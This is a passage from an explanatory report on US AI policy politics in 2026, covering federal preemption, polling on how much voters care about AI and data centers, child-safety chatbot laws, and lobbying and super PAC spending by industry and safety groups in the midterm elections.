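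Passing a federal safety law will be harder than blocking preemption. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and they do not have the votes to override Trump if he vetoes the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation, though in June he had signed an order setting up voluntary tests of new models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

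The obvious bargain would give Democrats binding safety rules and give Trump the single national standard he has demanded since 2025. The FRONTIER Act is closer to that bargain than the SAFE AI Act, which would not preempt state laws. Democrats may see no need to hurry, since a deadlock leaves the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force. AI companies would have to keep complying with those laws and any that other states add, so they have more reason than before to accept federal duties in exchange for a uniform rule.

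## How much do voters care about AI, and which AI issues move them?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but very few choose a candidate because of it. The issue has low salience, meaning that voters give it little weight. A legislator who blocks a popular bill takes little risk if its supporters will have forgotten the vote by the next election.

### Quiet and noisy politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, compares the rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many workers may lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules, and parties and legislatures mostly stay out of it. Business leaders generally got the rules they preferred, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book.

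In what Culpepper calls quiet politics, few legislators understand the subject, so they defer to the managers who do. In noisy politics, large numbers of voters care about an issue for a sustained period, and parties can gain by taking it up. In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2012) sums up his finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

Olson explained why a dispersed public does not form a lobby. If Culpepper is right, the public may not need one, because politicians who believe that voters are watching will compete for their support. But an issue's salience depends partly on what campaigners and companies do. Bonardi and Keim (2005), in *Corporate political strategies for widely salient issues*, describe how activists can set off a cascade of public concern and how firms try to prevent one. So when business wins on a quiet issue,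 it may be partly because business kept the issue quiet.

Even when an issue gets a lot of public attention, some decisions about it can go largely unnoticed. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) concludes that low-profile lobbying is doing well even in a period of loud, populist politics. Many New Yorkers had opinions about AI in December 2025, but probably few knew that Governor Hochul and legislators were arguing over whether companies should report incidents within 72 hours or 15 days.

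### What Americans tell pollsters

Support for regulating AI is broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a nationally representative survey in which 65 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed. More respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade (42 per cent) than a positive one (17 per cent).

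Americans have grown more uneasy about AI since 2021. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026) reports that half of adults told the Pew Research Center in June 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned in 2025.

People who want AI regulated do not necessarily trust the government to do it. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The same article reports that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. Opponents of a bill could appeal to that distrust. The Annenberg question also included no cost or specific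 rule, and the polls on SB 1047 had already shown how far support can fall when a pollster describes a bill's costs.

Few voters name AI when pollsters ask about their priorities. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 Pew survey of 3,554 adults, including 2,779 registered voters. Pew asked which one issue people most wanted their district's congressional candidates to talk about, and let them answer in their own words. Among registered voters, 29 per cent named something economic, 9 per cent government ethics and reform, and 7 per cent immigration. Pew published every answer that reached 4 per cent, and AI was not among them. This is a hard test, because respondents had to think of AI unprompted and choose it over every other issue. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a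 similar result from Gallup's October survey, in which the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran ranked highest.

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living appeared on 93 per cent of their lists, and AI or data centers on 6 per cent. By Arnold's reasoning, legislators' fear of voters matters more than what voters are thinking about now, and these answers suggest that legislators had little fear of voters over AI that spring.

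In Pew's July survey, 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 subjects listed. The next highest was 33 per cent, for the budget deficit. Either party could therefore have earned credit for regulating AI, much as Nixon and Muskie both tried to do with clean air, but only if enough voters cared.

### How many people voted on AI?

An exit poll NBC News published in November 2026 seems to show that AI had become a major issue. In it, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centers had played a crucial or major part in their choice of candidate for Congress. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) splits that figure into 23 per cent who chose "crucial" and 33 per cent who chose "major".

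Voters could give the same answer about any number of issues, and most gave it for several. Ninety per cent gave it for government corruption, 89 per cent for the cost of living, 74 per cent for the war in Iran and 73 per cent for immigration enforcement. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the 56 per cent could include both voters who feared higher electricity bills and voters who feared that AI would escape human control. The figure also doesn't show which way the issue moved voters, although the same poll found that 76 per cent opposed a data center in their own community.

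Asking people how much something mattered encourages them to say it mattered at least somewhat. The polling firm TrueDot tested this in late October by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all before asking how much, and 33 per cent said they had. OpenAI paid for the survey and may have preferred a low number, but because the halves were random, the 24-point gap must come almost entirely from the wording. The second version probably misses some people for whom the issue mattered slightly.

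| Poll in 2026 | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | How big a factor AI and data centers were | 56% crucial or major |
| TrueDot, October, first half | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced them | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, October, second half | Whether those positions influenced them at all, then how much | 33% influenced |
| AP Voter Poll, November | How important AI data centers were | About 25% crucial |
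| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| TrueDot, October | The most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

The AP Voter Poll is the largest of these polls, with about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). The share of its voters who called AI "crucial" is close to NBC's figure. So roughly a quarter of voters gave AI great weight when pollsters raised it, and perhaps one in thirty put it first.

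Even 3 per cent of voters could matter, since in a House race with 300,000 voters that is 9,000 people, more than the margin in some close seats. But they change the result only if they would otherwise have voted for the other candidate or stayed at home. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. Many of them would surely have done so anyway, in a year when Trump was unpopular and prices were high.

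The lowest figure came from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm run by Brent Buchanan. He told a panel that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, as Mills (2026) recounts in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This suggests that the public could be roused on AI, which is close to what Arnold meant by an inattentive public.

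### Why data centers rouse people

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 measures in favour of data centers (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review large developments. Lundry counted 47 measures, including more moratoriums in Maine, and found the same single exception.

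In February, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the rezoning. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80 per cent of voters voted to overturn the rezoning anyway.

Opposition to data centers seems to have hardened quickly. In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026, Gallup found seven in ten against having one in their community, as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports. The two questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. Unlike on many issues, majorities of both parties agreed. In CBS's exit poll, 87 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community.

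Opposition to data centers grows as they get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, people in New Jersey split evenly, 40 per cent to 40, on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent opposed them in their own town. People evidently give more weight to the local costs of a building than to their general opinion of AI.

Data centers can harm some neighbours enough to make them a concentrated interest. In *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Desjardins reports complaints about noise, falling property values and heavy use of energy and water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new data center lowers the value of 200 nearby houses, each worth $300,000, by 5 per cent. Each household loses $15,000, which is 3,000 times the $5 that a Californian would gain from the imaginary safety law described earlier. That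 loss gives an owner good reason to spend an evening at a council meeting, and other affected neighbours are easy to find. This meets all of Arnold's conditions for attention, including neighbours willing to complain in public.

Higher electricity bills are a more diffuse cost, because a utility can spread them across all its customers. But people see a bill every month, and they believe they know who caused the increase. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centers, 23 per cent chose electricity bills, 15 per cent harm from AI, 15 per cent strain on the grid, and 13 per cent water use. Residents can also respond by voting against a data center, an option they don't have with grocery prices.

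A local ballot measure also avoids many of the difficulties of lawmaking. Voters decide a single question, which nobody can hide in a tax bill, and the result does not need a governor's signature. Yet the 40 victories are weaker evidence about the whole country, because campaigners often put the measures on the ballot where a dispute already existed. Nine of the 41 measures were also non-binding, and a company that loses in one town can try the next.

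Lundry's figures also suggest that voters respond more to an object they can picture than to a procedure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on having data centers locally | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
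| Rule about procedure that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The last group is small, and excluding Harwood raises its average to 57 per cent. The difference is still large, and frontier safety laws consist almost entirely of procedures.

### Children and chatbots

The public case against chatbots that talk to children depends on what happened to particular children, because these chatbots give no one a concentrated financial stake comparable to that of a data center's neighbours. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and became a prominent campaigner. In August 2025, in the last weeks of the California legislature's session, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide.

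The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will give generously to save one named child but resist a small tax that would prevent many deaths among strangers. Bereaved parents can make a general danger specific by naming the child they lost. They also have a motive that Olson's calculation leaves out, since no law can make up for their loss, and companies can't easily accuse them of self-interest. Other parents easily imagine themselves in the same position.

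California's legislature passed two bills on "companion" chatbots, which keep up a humanlike relationship with the user, in September 2025. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must issue a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to a machine and should take a break, and they must take measures to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation may sue. AB 1064, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have gone further by forbidding companies to offer children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or other specified dangers.

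On 13 October, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, objecting that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors' use of these products. These decisions closely resemble his decisions on frontier AI. He signed SB 243 and SB 53, which required companies to adopt and disclose precautions, and vetoed AB 1064 and SB 1047, which would have kept a dangerous product off the market. Even grieving parents did not win the kind of rule that companies resisted most, though they did help to win a right for private citizens to sue under SB 243, a right that SB 53 does not include.

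Public attention did not stop late amendments from weakening SB 243 either. Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, withdrew its support for SB 243 after those changes. Culpepper's theory can explain this if we apply it to individual clauses as well as whole subjects. Most voters would have thought it risky for a politician to vote against protecting children, but hardly any could have named the provisions removed in the last weeks.

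After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure that would have put similar restrictions to California's voters in November 2026. A ballot measure was attractive because the governor cannot veto one. OpenAI responded with its own measure, and in January 2026 the two agreed on a joint version that included age checks, parental controls, independent safety audits and limits on advertising to children. Some other child-safety campaigners called it too weak. Early in 2026 the partners dropped the ballot campaign and turned to the legislature, so voters never decided the question.

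A joint proposal was better for OpenAI than a public campaign against a children's charity, in which its money might have hurt its case. The threat of a popular vote had pushed the company to negotiate, but the deal also let it help write the proposal.

### Nobody knows yet whom a catastrophe would hurt

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would hurt far more people than a noisy data centre or a single chatbot, but there are not yet any affected neighbours or bereaved parents to speak about it. Its potential victims do not know who they are and do not live near one another, and the harm may come years after a legislature decides, or never. Most of the people who warn about it are researchers, who can explain the risk but have not been harmed by it.

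None of the polls in the table above ranked catastrophic risk separately from other worries about AI. TrueDot's "harm from AI" category is the closest, but it could cover anything from lost jobs to an engineered pandemic. Majorities supported SB 1047 when pollsters described catastrophes to them, so campaigners have favourable opinion to work with, but voters lack an occasion to express it. The same was true of drug safety before thalidomide. A disaster would provide an occasion, but only after people had been hurt, and a frontier safety law is meant to prevent that harm.

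### Does anger about one issue help another?

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told the same panel as Buchanan that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI was doing. If people are angry with the industry in general, a politician can respond with whatever bill is available, and supporters of frontier safety have bills ready. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that both Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, who beat him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, campaigned on AI safety.

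The timing does not suggest that anger about data centers has had a strong effect on frontier safety legislation so far. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law in 2025, when data centers were still a minor national issue. In 2026, when anger was much greater, Congress went into the election without passing a frontier safety law. Congress has many other reasons not to act, so its inaction does not prove that the anger was irrelevant, but the states evidently did not need it to pass their laws, and it was not enough to get one through Congress.

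Legislators' positions provide a second test of whether hostility to data centers carries over to AI safety and regulation. Newsweek scored every sitting member of Congress on AI from 1, for a sceptic, to 5, for a booster. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If that hostility carried over, Democrats should also have been clearly more sceptical on AI safety and regulation, but the parties' averages on those issues were close. The scores are a magazine's ratings of votes and statements, and party averages can hide links between individual members' views on the two subjects. Still, the lack of a party divide on safety helps supporters of a safety law, who need votes from both parties. Tying their cause to opposition to data centers might bring them some publicity but lose them Republican support.

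Measures that have nothing to do with safety may also satisfy the anger. A town that bans data centers has not made any model safer, because the developer can train the same model elsewhere. A legislator can vote for lower electricity bills or rest breaks for young chatbot users and truthfully tell voters that he stood up to the AI companies.

Whether attention to child safety crowds out frontier safety probably depends on how legislators package the issues. California enacted SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on child safety, within two weeks of each other, so attention to child safety did not prevent a law on catastrophic risk. In Congress the two issues have come closer to competing, because both the White House's offer to Blackburn and the FRONTIER Act included concessions on child safety in return for preemption. In negotiations like these, a child-safety group can get what it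 wants and leave, while the people who might die in a future catastrophe have no representative of their own to object.

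## Who pays for each side, and what did the money buy in the 2026 elections?

Before the November 2026 elections, AI companies both lobbied politicians already in office and spent money to influence who got elected. Large technology companies spent heavily on lobbying, but groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more on candidates than the industry's main network did. The best-known funder of those groups is Anthropic, which is also an AI company.

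### Lobbying

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter. According to a count by Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics, cited by Quartz, technology and AI companies including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI spent $50 million in the first nine months of 2025. That is more than either side spent on federal candidates in the whole 2026 campaign. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports another $20 million in lobbying by 11 companies and their trade associations in the first three months of 2026.

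The first four figures below come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Meta's figure, the highest of any large technology company that quarter, comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The last figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the government watchdog POGO.

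| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million |

The newer companies are catching up with Google and Microsoft. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while the two older companies spent about as much as in earlier years.

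These totals are a poor measure of the effort against AI safety laws. Google also lobbies about antitrust and Nvidia about chip exports, and neither the federal forms nor California's divide a company's total by bill or show which side the money was on. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His point about nonprofits is better supported, because federal tax law limits how much a charity may lobby. Research organisations such as the Center for AI Safety have therefore had to set up separate "action funds" to campaign for bills.

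### The election networks

The AI industry copied its election strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how a crypto super PAC called Fairshake raised an enormous sum for the 2024 elections, then used it to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to do the same for AI. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it, and two smaller groups joined in 2026. The table relies mainly on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups and their donors.

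| Network | Best-known donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation, under one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties |
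| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, and unions of teachers and professors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry |

Leading the Future also wants to defeat legislators who push for tougher rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Its other donors include Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

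Each of the two big networks has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can tailor its message to each party's voters. Each also has a nonprofit that need not name its donors. The technology writer Molly White complains in her newsletter, Citation Needed, that Leading the Future's layers of committees hide the original source of its money. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, has filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission. It accuses Leading the Future's two party super PACs of hiding who they paid by sending over 90 per cent of their spending through newly created Delaware companies (Birnbaum, 2026).

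Anthropic gave to Public First Action, the nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, so Anthropic did not pay for Public First's campaign ads. But when Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, the group can save its other donations for supporting candidates. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the nonprofit said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. The public does not know who gave most of the other $60 million. Anthropic gave its second $20 million later.

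Guardrails Alliance had much less money. It began in June with $5 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). It aimed to attack candidates of either party who were backed with AI money, whatever their views on AI.

### Why the totals differ

According to a tracker run by the news site Transformer, safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million on federal candidates by 6 November and the industry side had spent $27.9 million, for a total of $72.3 million. Stan reported on 5 November that White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

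The later count is smaller, so the dates do not explain the gap. The counts may differ because each tracker chooses which committees count as AI groups. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a "curated set" that its staff picked using filings, news reports and company disclosures. The trackers may also have recorded the industry's late spending differently. In South Carolina's Senate race, for example, Transformer's data showed Leading the Future's network spending $3.2 million, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million.

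A rough calculation suggests that most of the missing money is on the industry's side. Citation Needed put spending by Leading the Future's network at $24.7 million in the summer, and the magazine WIRED put the network's general election spending at about $10 million. Together these come to almost $35 million, though they may overlap slightly. That is about $7 million more than Transformer's figure for the whole industry side, and the extra $7 million is close to the difference between the two trackers. Even with it included, the industry spent less on candidates than its opponents.

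Other totals in the news measured different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries alone |
| $79 million | Spending on federal candidates by every AI group on White's list |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, including money not spent on candidates |
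| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The $180 million figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), and the $250 million figure comes from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The crypto industry accounts for about $170 million of White's figure, and she attributes $79 million to AI.

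Fundraising announcements are less reliable than any of these, because a super PAC that hopes to frighten politicians has a reason to announce the largest number it can defend. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Yet Citation Needed's summer count shows that the network's three super PACs had raised only $75.8 million. The rest may have been pledges or money held by its nonprofit.

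### The campaign against Alex Bores

More than a third of the AI money went to the Democratic primary on 23 June in New York's 12th congressional district. The district covers central Manhattan and has the highest income per head in the country, according to a public radio report carried by WYSU (2026). Jerry Nadler, its long-serving congressman, was retiring, and whoever won the primary was almost certain to win the seat. Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, entered a field of nine. Leading the Future made him its first big target, arguing in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

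| Outside spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Safety groups, for Bores | about $19 million |
| Leading the Future, against Bores | about $8 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, for Micah Lasher | about $10 million |

The first two figures come from Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), and the third from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Total spending on the race was about $37 million, including Bloomberg's money. The $27 million that many accounts give as the total covers only the AI groups. Stan puts Public First's own share at about $15 million, while Sledge's total for the two main networks implies roughly $13 million. The remainder probably came from allies such as Dream NYC, whose donors worked at Anthropic, the trading firm Jane Street and even OpenAI.

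Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came second, about four points behind, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

Outside groups spent slightly more to help Bores than others spent to attack him or promote Lasher, so Bores did not lose for lack of money. But Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI, and observers had expected him to win. Nadler had chosen Lasher as his successor, and City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) describes Lasher's base on the West Side, Nadler's own part of the district. Lasher had also once worked for Governor Kathy Hochul, who had rewritten Bores's bill six months before she stood beside Lasher at his victory party.

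The attack ads could still have decided such a close race, since persuading just over two voters in a hundred to choose Lasher instead of Bores would have been enough. But the attacks also made Bores nationally famous and attracted most of the $19 million. Nobody can tell from the result whether he would have done better if Leading the Future had ignored him.

Leading the Future did not get a friendlier congressman. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had co-sponsored AI legislation himself, and after the vote he promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. Opposing AI regulation would have gained him little, because most Democratic voters favour it and he would have given his rival a popular issue. Richard Nixon had similar reasons for not leaving the issue of clean air to Edmund Muskie. Because Lasher sounded as tough on AI as Bores,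 the issue did less to distinguish them, and voters could choose on other grounds.

Neither company had paid to elect him, so he was free to tell both in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million, mostly on candidates who lost. Their advertisements only occasionally mentioned their industries and instead promised to fight President Trump and support liberal policies, according to Fortune (2026). Avoiding the subject makes sense for an unpopular sponsor, but it also means that a victory would have been weak evidence of what voters thought of AI. The tactic failed in Illinois, where the companies' involvement became an issue anyway.

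### The November results

After New York, the two main networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent mostly on candidates in safe seats who were going to win anyway.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how backing favourites inflates a group's win rate. Fairshake boasted that it had backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A useful assessment of the AI groups must therefore leave out most of the safe seats.

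In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, where Democrats had not won a Senate race since 1998. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Candidates backed by the network also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. Alliance for a Better Future, a separate group that supports AI and backs Republicans, was on the losing side in three Senate races. One of its candidates was Susan Collins of Maine, who had helped remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill.

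Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. It backed Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. His victory shows that a politician can write AI safety bills and still win in the industry's home region. But San Francisco reliably elects Democrats, so his win isn't evidence of how such a record would fare in a swing district.

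The next table sorts the candidates whose results Gage reports by party and by who supported them.

| Supported by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won (Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener) | 1 won (Ricketts), 4 lost (De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer) |
| Leading the Future, outside safe seats | 1 won (Moskowitz) | 3 lost (Graham, Flint, Buckhout) |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | 3 lost (Collins, Rogers, Hinson) |

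Five of the nine safety-backed candidates won, compared with one of the seven industry-backed candidates. Most of this gap seems to reflect party. All five Democrats won, whichever side had paid for their ads, and ten of the eleven Republicans lost. Among Republicans, the safety side won one of its five races and the industry won none of its six, a difference too small to mean much. The two networks met directly in Florida's 25th district, where the industry's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the safety network's Republican, Scott Singer.

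Democrats gained more than 40 House seats on election night, and in such a year their candidates win close races for many reasons. Measuring the effect of AI money would require comparing similar districts with and without it, or at least checking whether the candidates it supported did better than their party did in nearby districts. Networks also decide where to spend after looking at the polls, so a group that mostly supports likely winners will appear effective even if its ads do nothing.

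The populist groups had the most impressive record. All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, and so did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in November. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the total is ten people. Nine were Republicans, and the Democratic wave is enough to explain their losses. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The wave cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not much evidence that AI money had begun to hurt the candidates it supported.

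Ohio's Senate race suggests how much spending an electoral wave can outweigh. The crypto industry spent heavily against Sherrod Brown in 2024 and claimed credit when he lost his seat. In 2026 it spent $64 million to stop him from returning, and he beat Husted. If $64 million could not save Husted, the much smaller sums from the AI groups are unlikely to have decided the race either way.

The primaries offer a somewhat better test because the candidates in each belong to the same party. In New York the better-financed candidate lost, and in Illinois the industries' money mostly failed. These contests suggest that AI money could not reliably win races, though it may have changed some margins. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

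### Can money deter legislators without winning elections?

Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the super PACs were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they promoted AI rules without the industry's agreement, and Public First wanted them to expect help. The signal can work even if the targeted candidate would have lost anyway, because other politicians may not know that.

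Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 state legislators are considering sponsoring a safety bill and the industry can afford to attack five of them. A typical sponsor has a 2.5 per cent chance of being attacked. If an attack lowers a politician's chance of winning the next election by 20 percentage points, sponsoring the bill lowers hers by half a point on average. A rational legislator who cared about the subject would accept that. The threat is a stronger deterrent to the bill's main author, whom the industry is most likely to single out, and to anyone who overestimates the risk.

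Bores's defeat may have made writing a bill look more dangerous to some legislators. But Public First showed that it would spend more than twice as much to defend a bill's author as the industry spent to attack him, which makes writing one less risky. The industry's losses in November probably weakened its threat further. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' power in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and that losing so many contested races has reduced that power. The same reasoning should apply to the AI super PACs. Still, Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, when an electoral wave may not favour its opponents.

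### Whom do the safety groups speak for?

The Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as "Big AI", a tiny group of companies, executives and investors whose money drowns out everyone else. On this view, the 2026 campaign was a quarrel within one elite. Kovacevich thinks the industry created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's support for state laws, and White told public radio that the fight mirrors the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Manhattan voters saw tens of millions of dollars' worth of advertising about a candidate's record on AI.

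The donors' backgrounds lend the charge some support. Amodei and many of Anthropic's researchers gave to Public First's super PACs, and employees usually own shares in the company. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Some of these donors belong to both groups in the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, in which people who want to protect the public and people who expect to profit support the same rule.

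The usual reply is that diffuse interests have always needed patrons. By Olson's logic, groups representing these interests often would not exist without rich donors. The source of a patron's wealth also does not determine what a group will ask for. The Ford Foundation's wealth came from making cars, yet the environmental groups it helped to start pressed for stricter pollution rules, including for cars.

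But unlike the Ford Foundation, Anthropic is a business that competes with the companies it wants Congress to regulate. It can also stop giving at any time, and the leaders of a group that depends on one very large donor know this. The condition that Anthropic's gifts not be spent on elections does not reduce this dependence.

Another test of a group is whether it asks for what the public wants. Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, so the safety groups are broadly on the majority's side, but their priorities differ. Voters who worry about AI talk mostly about electricity bills, jobs and children, and Lasher chose similar subjects for his victory speech. Public First was founded to deal mainly with the dangers of the most advanced models. It has also tried to build support where it is weakest, through a $15 million project aimed at conservatives (Baeza Garcia,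 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

A disagreement between the funder and the public would reveal more. Data centers could cause one, because most people oppose having them nearby and Anthropic needs them as much as OpenAI does. A network that depends on Anthropic's money would find it awkward to lead a campaign against them, even if its staff wanted to.

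Membership groups have taken up more of these everyday complaints. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 grassroots organisations, including the climate group Sunrise and the liberal network Indivisible, that ask politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. The pledge names only Leading the Future, so a candidate could sign it and still accept help from Public First. The teachers' and professors' unions back Guardrails Alliance. Because unions can charge dues and have a stake in how AI affects their members' work, they are a more durable source of money than one company's goodwill.

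Groups that campaign about jobs, schools and data centers need patrons less, but they also have less reason to campaign about a catastrophe that may never happen. If Anthropic and a few wealthy donors withdrew, their campaigns would probably continue, while the campaign for rules on catastrophic risk would lose much of its funding.

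## Do AI laws keep their force once public attention moves on?

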